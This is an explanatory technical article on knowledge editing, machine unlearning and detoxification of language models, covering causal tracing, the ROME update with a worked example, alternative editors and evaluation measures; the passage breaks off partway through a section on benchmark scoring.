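# Knowledge editing, machine unlearning and detoxification of language models

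## What the three methods change in a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, and afterwards they often find behaviour they want to change. The model may name a former official as the current one, give out a private person's home address, or answer a harmless question with an insult. Training a new model on corrected text for each such complaint would cost far too much, so researchers have developed three families of cheaper methods. Knowledge editing changes a model's answer about a chosen fact to a specified new answer while leaving other behaviour alone. Machine unlearning makes a trained model behave as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge. Detoxification lowers the rate at which a model produces abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful text.

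Researchers now often treat these methods together. For example, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI*, group editing and unlearning with interventions on a running model as "post-training knowledge control". All of these methods face the same obstacle. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a trained model, unlike a database, has no entry for a single training example that someone could find and delete.

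### From a prompt to the next word

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then a product of single steps, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, a text of $T$ tokens has the probability

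$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. Training starts from weights that predict badly and adjusts them, a little at a time, to lower a loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual one:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that came next. Street addresses, grammar rules and racial slurs all affect the same weights through this same procedure, which does not sort facts by category.

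Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a vector that represents it at a given layer. The layers update this vector by addition. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}.$$

Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer) transforms each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential interpretation of this step as a memory lookup, in which the columns of the first matrix detect patterns in the input and the rows of the second contain what the layer adds in response. Several editing methods are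 based on this interpretation.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Because the layers only add to the hidden state and the last matrix is linear, a token's logit is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum of contributions from every attention and MLP layer. A token can therefore be made less likely by changing any of many contributions, and most of those changes leave the others unchanged.

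After this first training, developers usually fine-tune the model before releasing it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments supply a reward, and training steers the model towards higher-reward answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on prompts with a preferred and a rejected continuation, without a separate reward. It raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one, usually with a term that keeps the model near its starting point. Fine-tuning and preference training both change the model's weights, and many methods in the three families are variations on these two kinds of training.

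### What the requester supplies

In knowledge editing, the requester supplies a question and a new answer. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) has a typical case: the question is who the president of Mexico is, and the new answer is Claudia Sheinbaum. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, state the goal exactly. Let $f_\theta$ be the original model and $(x_e,y_e)$ the question and its new answer. Let $I$ be the set of inputs to which the new fact applies, which includes every rewording of the question, and let $O$ be all other inputs. The edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ should satisfy

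$$f_{\theta_e}(x)=\begin{cases}y_e & \text{if } x\in I,\\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x\in O.\end{cases}$$

A question about who was president in 2020 belongs to $O$ and should keep its old answer. But the definition does not properly handle questions like "How old is the president of Mexico?", whose right answer also changes with the office-holder, but not to "Claudia Sheinbaum". Read strictly, the formula puts this question in $O$, which means the model should keep giving the old, wrong age. Much of the later work on evaluating edits deals with such questions.

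Machine unlearning starts with a set of data to forget and doesn't specify a new answer to replace it. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) call this the main difference from editing, since unlearning need not aim for a particular state of knowledge. If the model must forget the private person's address, the forget set $D_f$ holds the training documents that contain it, and the retain set $D_r$ holds the rest. The classical standard of success is a second model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Because training involves chance, exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights to have the same probability distribution as the weights of that retrained model.

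This standard is mostly impractical for large models because retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot see the training data. Qiu and colleagues therefore adopt a working goal that the model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. More fundamentally, the requester often cannot list the documents to be forgotten. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a fact or a capability may come from unknown records. Researchers therefore write or collect texts about the person or subject to use as the forget set, which can miss records that contributed to what the model learned.

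Detoxification starts from a kind of text to avoid, such as insults in reply to harmless prompts. Deleting one insult would achieve nothing, since the model can produce endless others. The requester has to convey the kind of text through examples or through a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses examples that pair each prompt with one toxic continuation and one harmless one.

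These definitions distinguish the three families by what is requested, because their techniques overlap. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) performs unlearning with an editing method that maps the unwanted knowledge to a predefined safe state. Salehoof and colleagues list DINM, a detoxification method, among the editing methods because it finds one "toxic layer" and changes only the MLP weights there. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue that their detoxification method counts as unlearning.

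### Factual and social norms

The requests are based on two norms. The factual norm requires a model's statements to be true and current. Outdated facts and false statements about people breach it. The social norm requires a model's language and help to stay within what a community accepts. It covers abusive text and hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone carry out an attack.

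Erasure requests also belong under the social norm. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still under debate. Regulators have still acted on privacy concerns about language models. Xu and colleagues recount that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024. A court challenge to the decision later succeeded. Copyright holders who object to a model reproducing their work make a similar demand.

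The two norms can conflict. The private person's address is true, but the request is for the model to stop giving it. A developer who used an editing method to replace it with an invented address would meet the request but introduce a falsehood. Developers can also make a model less accurate by accident. Salehoof and colleagues describe attempts to remove social bias that forced models to treat groups alike, which corrupted valid common knowledge such as the biological difference between "mom" and "dad".

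### The common objective

Many methods in all three families can be written in one form. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\vartheta$ the candidates for new ones:

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\vartheta}\; L_{\text{target}}(\vartheta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\vartheta)+\gamma\,\Omega(\vartheta,\theta).$$

This objective favours new weights that do well on the target cases and penalises changed behaviour on all other cases. The optional term $\Omega$ penalises moving the weights far from their original values. Xu and colleagues give this form for most optimisation-based unlearning methods, and Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the same form for editing in *KnowledgeSmith*.

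The families differ mainly in the target loss. For an edit it can be $-\log P(y_e\mid x_e)$, which falls as the new answer becomes more probable. The simplest unlearning loss is the ordinary training loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so minimising it lowers the address's probability. A detoxification loss can fall as the polite continuation becomes more probable relative to the insult. The penalty $L_{\text{keep}}$ is much the same in all three families. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, for instance, measure how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's at each token of harmless texts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

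No computer can check a model's behaviour in all other cases, so the penalty for changing other behaviour is computed on a sample, usually the retain set, and protects behaviour only so far as that sample represents it. Xu and colleagues note that how well one well-known unlearning method protects harmless knowledge depends on what its retain data cover. A low penalty at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that nothing else broke.

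The weight $\lambda$ also causes a problem, because a penalty lets progress on the target cases offset damage elsewhere. The reversed training loss puts no limit on this trade. As the probability of the address approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the target loss can outweigh any fixed penalty. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) replaces the reversed loss with a bounded one and turns the penalty into a constraint, so that training can remove the target information only while performance on the retained data stays within a set limit.

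### Four places to intervene

A developer can act on the training data, the weights, the hidden states while the model runs, or the choice of output words.

Methods that work on the training data delete the unwanted documents and train the model again. A scheme called SISA reduces the retraining needed by splitting the data into parts and saving copies of the model during training, so that retraining can start from a copy that was not trained on the deleted documents. Qiu and colleagues say this approach offers verifiable guarantees, but developers can use it only if they planned for it before training.

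Most methods in the three families change the model's weights. Some fine-tune all the weights, and others rewrite a single matrix in one MLP layer. Anyone who then copies the weights gets the altered version.

Some methods change a model's hidden states instead of its weights. One is to add a vector to the hidden states, or subtract one, each time the model runs. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used this technique to steer one feature at the fifth layer of GPT-2, a small and old model, and brought the model's toxicity close to zero at the strongest settings. Instructions and examples in the prompt also change the hidden states without changing the weights.

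Finally, a developer can leave the model's computation untouched but change its output. A filter can screen finished text. DExperts, a method that Qiu and colleagues describe, adjusts word probabilities while the model generates text. At every step, it combines the main model's predictions with those of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model to steer the choice away from unwanted words.

None of these methods changes information that a product keeps outside the model. Xu and colleagues warn that changing the model alone does not fulfil the request if an assistant can still look up the address in a search index or in its stored memory of past conversations.

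### Outputs, representations and the influence of data

An intervention can change a model's outputs, its internal representations (the information readable from its hidden states), or the influence of particular training data on its weights. Which of these it changes depends a good deal on where it acts.

| Where the developer acts | Outputs | Internal representations | Influence of the training data |
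|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, with retraining | Often change, without guarantee | Form anew | Ends for the deleted documents |
| Weights | Change on the target cases, if the method works | Vary with the method | Uncertain without a retrained model to compare |
| Hidden states during use | Change while the intervention runs | Change while it runs | Stays |
| Choice of output words | Change while the control runs | Stay | Stays |

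Retraining a model without certain data removes the influence of that data, but the model may still produce the unwanted output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrains an image model from scratch. The model could still produce pictures that resemble him, because models generalise beyond the exact content of their training data.

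Changes to the weights can fail in the opposite way, by altering the model's output while leaving the information in its hidden states. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues note that after DPO and similar training, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input) can still find directions that mark harmful content, even though the model produces less of it. Their own method tries to make the hidden states of toxic and harmless continuations indistinguishable. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, $z=Wh+b$, so identical final states must give identical next-token probabilities. The converse does not hold, and a model that gives acceptable answers on every tested prompt may still carry the old information in its hidden states, where a different prompt or a little further training could bring it out. Researchers therefore distinguish suppressing knowledge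 from removing it.

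## How a single fact is located and rewritten

Suppose someone wants a language model to answer that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. Fine-tuning the model on that sentence is the obvious method, but it tends to change other answers too. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, by adjusting one MLP matrix to insert one false fact at a time. The model learned the new answer in every case, but for about 90% of questions about similar subjects, it also gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which was still correct. If a fact has a definite place in the weights, an editing method could avoid this damage by changing only that place. Many methods assume that facts are stored this way, and researchers have debated that assumption since 2023.

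### MLP layers as key-value memories

The assumption draws on the interpretation of MLP layers as a memory lookup. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's output as a sum over pairs of vectors, which, leaving out constant terms, is

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state entering the layer, $f$ turns negative numbers into zero, the keys $k_i$ are the columns of the first matrix, and the values $v_i$ are the rows of the second. The layer adds each value in proportion to how well $x$ matches its key, as measured by their dot product.

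Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for repeated patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

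The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was also the next word in the passage that best matched the corresponding key. The two words almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still could not be interpreted this simply.

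The same experiments also give reason to doubt that one key-value pair holds one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word the whole layer favoured was not the top word of any single pair. So an MLP layer may work as a memory, but its output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues asked a narrower question, namely which hidden states carry the information that a model needs to recall one particular fact. They wrote a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle), and devised a test called causal tracing. It has four steps:

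1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Save every hidden state and note the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the hidden state saved in the first step. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
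4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the right object $o$ in the noisy run, the effect of the hidden state at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{effect}(i,\ell)=P_*\big(o\mid h_i^{(\ell)}\text{ restored}\big)-P_*(o).$$

Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where restoration helps. In one run shown in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

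Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, could complete correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%, which the noise reduced to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. This strong effect in the middle layers, while the model is still processing the subject's name, was a new finding. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

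Meng and colleagues then restored only what the MLP layers or only what attention had added. At the last subject token, the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They also restored a hidden state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that those states act through the MLP layers above them. From these results, they proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

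However, the evidence supports a group of neighbouring layers more than a single layer. The 6.6-point effect came from restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers together, and restoring just one had a negligible effect. The last subject token isn't always the decisive one. In a prompt about who made Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". Larger models, including GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, showed a similar overall pattern, though attention played a larger part in the first layers.

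### ROME: rewriting one matrix

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to write false facts into a single MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the layer's second matrix, $W$. They also use the word "key" differently from Geva and colleagues. In ROME, the key $k$ is the whole vector of match scores $f(x\cdot k_i)$ that enters $W$, and the value is the whole vector $Wk$ that comes out. Others have adopted this usage, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also calls the activations keys.

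The derivation treats $W$ as a memory that training has already filled. Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys that the layer has to handle, and let the columns of $V$ be the values it should return for them. On this view, training chose $W$ to make the squared error $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$ as small as possible, which implies

$$WKK^\top=VK^\top .$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should keep the same error as small as possible, but it must return exactly $v$ for the key $k$:

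$$\min_{\hat W}\lVert \hat WK-V\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat Wk=v .$$

The standard method for such problems introduces a vector of unknowns $\Lambda$ (the Lagrange multipliers) for the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

$$\hat WKK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k^\top .$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$, which nobody knows for a real model. With $C=KK^\top$, what remains is $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k^\top$. Because $C$ is symmetric, this means

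$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top .$$

The constraint $\hat Wk=v$ fixes the last unknown as $\Lambda=(v-Wk)/\big((C^{-1}k)^\top k\big)$, and the complete update is

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

The first factor, $v-Wk$, is the desired output minus the old matrix's output. The second factor determines which inputs receive this correction. The product of a column vector and a row vector is a matrix of rank one, which explains the method's name. $C$ is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), and multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the update because the constant cancels.

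#### An example in two dimensions

Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the layer at first returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key $k=(0.6,\,0.8)$ to give the value $v=(1,\,0)$. The old output is $Wk=(0.6,\,0.8)$, so the correction is $v-Wk=(0.4,\,-0.8)$. The denominator is $0.36+0.64=1$. The new matrix is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.24&0.32\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

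Multiplying it by $(0.6,\,0.8)$ gives $(1,\,0)$, as the editor wanted. The key $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ is at right angles to $k$, and its output is still $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. But the key $(1,\,0)$ now gives $(1.24,\,-0.48)$, although nobody asked for that change. In general, another key $q$ receives the correction multiplied by

$$s(q)=\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top q}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

which here is 0.6 for $(1,\,0)$. An edit therefore leaks to other keys in proportion to their similarity to the edited one.

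The matrix $C$ can make this leak less harmful by shifting it from common key directions to rare ones. Suppose ordinary text produces much larger keys along the first axis, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The share of the correction that $(1,\,0)$ receives then falls from 0.6 to about 0.21, while the share for $(0,\,1)$ rises from 0.8 to about 1.10.

The text used to estimate $C$ determines what counts as common. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia articles. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Moir* that a class of update formulas, of which the one above is the single-fact case, depends on the material to be preserved only through $C$. Wikipedia contains little mathematics or program code, so a $C$ estimated from it protects those skills poorly. In their test with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, the model OLMo-2 solved 35.2% of school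 mathematics problems after 2,000 edits when $C$ came from Wikipedia, and 48.5% when $C$ came from the mixture of texts the model was trained on.

#### Where the key and the value come from

To find $k$, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and reads the vector entering $W$ at the name's last token. The vector depends somewhat on the words before the name, so ROME averages it over several random openings that the model itself generates. (The main text of the paper gives 50 openings, and the appendix gives 20.)

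To find $v$, ROME leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the layer's output at that token. The search takes up to 20 steps of gradient descent on a loss with two parts. Leaving out the averaging over openings and a weighting factor, it is

$$\mathcal L(z)=-\log P_z(o^*\mid p)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big).$$

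In the first part, $p$ is the prompt about the fact and $o^*$ is the new answer. In the second, $p'$ is a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a", and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises any change in how the model continues it. This is meant to preserve the model's description of what kind of thing the subject is, but it doesn't always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model generated the statement that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for its Office software.

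The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor for GPT-2 XL, and it often changes what else the model writes about the subject. After Meng and colleagues edited the model to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it also described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change.

The key is the hidden state at the end of "Space Needle", and it can't depend on the words that come after the name because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the prompt starts with the name, the key is the same whether the question is about the tower's city or its height. The value alone must contain enough detail for later layers to change one answer and keep the other. An edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit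 from "The Space Needle is in Seattle".

The algebra does not require a transformer, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to matrices in Mamba, a different architecture for language models. The update is also detectable because all rows of the added matrix are multiples of a single vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this regularity to identify the edited layer.

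### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with generalization peaking at layer 18. This matched the tracing map, and they took it as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

Their comparison averaged over many facts, but Hase and colleagues checked whether the match holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is, an edit at layer 6 of GPT-J should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6. They took 652 facts that the model could complete and compared tracing effects with the success of ROME edits at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7%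 of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where editors of this kind usually work, and ROME could still change them.

These percentages need to be read with care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation in scores therefore probably comes from edits failing at that one layer, which left tracing little to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rewordings and similar subjects instead, and also with another localization method, another model and another dataset. Success at nearly every layer is also hard to reconcile with the original assumption that an edit has to hit the right spot.

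*Does Localization Inform Editing?* also tested whether tracing might be informative for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relationship was clearest in an artificial task modelled on tracing, in which the editor adds noise to the subject and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Even there, the choice of layer mattered far more. Tracing didn't help with erasure, which also matters for unlearning because some unlearning methods begin by looking for the layers that hold the unwanted knowledge.

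One reply is that tracing shows where information about the answer is present as the model processes a prompt, whereas editing tests where a change can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues favour this reading, but they don't dismiss tracing, which correctly singled out the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit can succeed outside the layer that tracing identifies because the layers' contributions add up, so a large enough one may override the others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, tracing's failure to predict the best layer is evidence against using it to choose where to edit, but not against the broader claim about MLP layers.

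The override explanation remains a hypothesis, and Hase and colleagues point out the difficulty that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. If the explanation is correct, an edit at layer 6 could change the answer while the original association stays in the weights of layers 16 to 20. A successful ROME edit is therefore not evidence that the old fact has been erased.

#### Evidence from 2026

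More recent work mostly supports the objection but qualifies it. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up studies on other models have confirmed the weak link between tracing and edit success. It proposes choosing the layer using gradients instead, which measure how sharply the probabilities of the old and new answers respond to small changes.

Tracing a single fact also gives unstable results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing picked layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on the prompt's wording. For the Space Needle, the layer moved from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but such shifts are a problem for any method that edits exactly one layer.

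*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in hidden words across a text instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were almost exactly the layers where edits worked (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit therefore varies between models. These correlations compare layers, as in the original work by Meng and colleagues, so the high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict the fact-by-fact result for GPT-J.

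The choice of layers may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text. Reliability was 94.8% when the editor always used the last three layers, 95.2% with layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0% with layers chosen separately for each input. The gap was wider on a stricter test of generalization, where the last three layers scored 70.9%, compared with 75.0% for layers chosen by tracing and 76.3% for layers chosen for each input.

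Researchers differ in how they choose which layers to edit. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgments with ROME at a software toolkit's default layer, without tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to select groups of layers, and traces a rule separately as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. On present evidence, tracing can suggest a region worth trying, but finding the best layer requires testing several.

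### Other ways to make an edit

Other editors don't search for the fact's location. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) offers a useful way to compare editors. Every edit involves two problems: what to change in the output (the write problem) and which inputs should receive the change (the address problem). ROME handles the address only implicitly, through the vector $C^{-1}k$, and the leak in the two-dimensional example occurred because the address was too broad.

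**A learned editor.** MEND trains a second, smaller network to produce weight updates. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight. For a single token passing through a layer $y=Wu$, this gradient is the product of two vectors,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,u^\top ,$$

so the editor network can work on the two vectors instead of the enormous matrix. It takes them in, returns altered versions, and their product becomes the update, usually for several of the last layers.

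According to Meng and colleagues, such an edit takes about a tenth of a second, but training the editor takes hours to days. The editor's success also depends on its training data. In their tests, a MEND editor trained on general text inserted 75.9% of a set of question-answer facts, while one trained on questions of the same type inserted 99.4%. Salehoof and colleagues also list sensitivity to new subject areas as a weakness of learned editors.

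SERAC, GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and add a memory that stores edits, with an explicit rule for using it.

- SERAC keeps the edits in a separate memory. A classifier judges whether a new question falls within the scope of one of them. If so, a second model answers on the basis of the stored edit, and otherwise the original model answers.
- GRACE works inside the network, with a codebook of hidden states and corrections attached to one layer. When an incoming hidden state is close enough to a stored one, GRACE uses the stored correction in place of the layer's normal output.
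- WISE puts new knowledge into a side memory next to the model's original one and routes each input to one or the other.

The difficult part of these designs is deciding when an edit applies. If GRACE accepts only very similar hidden states, a reworded question will not match the stored entry. Li and colleagues found that GRACE applied its edits to almost no rewordings in their tests.

Their own method, ALOE, puts the rule inside an MLP layer. It replaces $Wh$, where $h$ is the input to the weight matrix $W$, with $Wh+Ug(h)$. The columns of $U$ contain the corrections, and $g(h)$ contains one gate per edit, which stays at exactly zero unless $h$ matches the edit's learned address. This prevents the gradual leak of a ROME update. When Li and colleagues matched questions to edits by raw hidden states, they picked the right edit among candidates about the same subject in 31% of cases, and learned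 addresses raised this to 86%. But the gates were too strict. After 839 edits to a Llama model, they averaged 0.86 for the original wording of a request and only 0.06 for rewordings.

**Edits in the prompt.** IKE stores new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question, and puts them into the prompt with examples of how to use them. It leaves the model's weights and architecture unchanged. Developers can easily inspect or delete an edit, but every question requires a search and a longer prompt.

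| Method | What it stores | Where | What decides whether an edit applies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | A rank-one change | One MLP matrix | Similarity between keys | About 2 seconds per edit (GPT-2 XL), and leaks to similar keys |
| MEND | A change computed by a trained editor | Matrices in several of the last layers | Similarity to the layer's input during the edit | Hours to days of training before the first edit |
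| SERAC | The edits themselves | A memory outside the model | A classifier | A classifier and a second model to train and run |
| GRACE | Hidden states with corrections | A codebook at one layer | Distance to a stored hidden state | A lookup for every input, and missed rewordings |
| WISE | New knowledge in separate weights | A side memory | A routing rule | Extra weights and a routing step |
| IKE | Facts and examples as text | The prompt | Text retrieval | A search and a longer prompt for every question |

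A ROME edit does not increase the model's size, because it overwrites existing weights. ALOE adds two vectors, a threshold, and a scale for each edit, so its storage and computation grow in proportion to the number of edits. Any design that keeps a separate record for each edit has a similar problem.

Methods that leave the original weights intact are easy to reverse, and Salehoof and colleagues count this among the methods' main practical advantages. Removing the codebook, the side memory or the retrieved text restores the original model, including its old answer. Kwon and colleagues object that such methods can't truly remove information. This hardly matters for an outdated fact about an office-holder, as long as the added component stays in place. But if the old answer is a private address, anyone who obtains the weights without that component can still get the address from the model.

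## When a changed fact counts as learned

Suppose an editor changes a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model now completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". One answer says little about whether the model has learned the change, so researchers score reliability, generalization, locality and portability. All four are averages of the same form. Let $f_i$ be the model after edit $i$, $Q_i$ a set of test questions for that edit, and $a(q)$ the right answer to question $q$. Then

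$$\text{score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q\in Q_i}\big[f_i(q)=a(q)\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the model's answer matches the right one and 0 if it does not. The measures differ in their questions and in what counts as right.

| Measure | Test questions | Right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The question used for the edit | The new answer | Where is the Eiffel Tower? Rome |
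| Generalization | Rewordings of that question | The new answer | Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower? Rome |
| Locality | Questions the edit should not affect | The original model's answer | Where is the Louvre? Paris |
| Portability | Questions whose answers follow from the edit and other facts | The answer after the change | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? Italy |

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower's country is the easiest consequence to score. Rome is in Italy, so the tower must be in Italy too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, list this kind of inference about locations among the logical rules that an edited model should respect. The tower's time zone is a poor test because France and Italy share one, so a model that ignored the edit would still answer correctly.

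After the edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a model giving directions to the tower from the Louvre should send visitors to a station or an airport instead of along the Seine, but the edit doesn't specify where in Rome the tower stands. It is even harder to decide what should change in the history of Paris. If workers moved the tower last year, it still stood over the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, and most of the city's history stays the same. If it was always in Rome, the fair had some other centrepiece. The edit is consistent with both histories, so a benchmark that accepted only one answer about the fair would be testing whether the model matched its author's guess.

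### How the usual test hides errors

The formula also does not specify when an output counts as matching the right answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed how much results depend on this. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions in ten categories, from three existing question-answering datasets. They tested six methods, FT-M (a form of fine-tuning), MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE, on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, though MEND did not work with Llama-3-8b. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly, more than 10,000 per model, and applied every edit to a fresh copy of the model.

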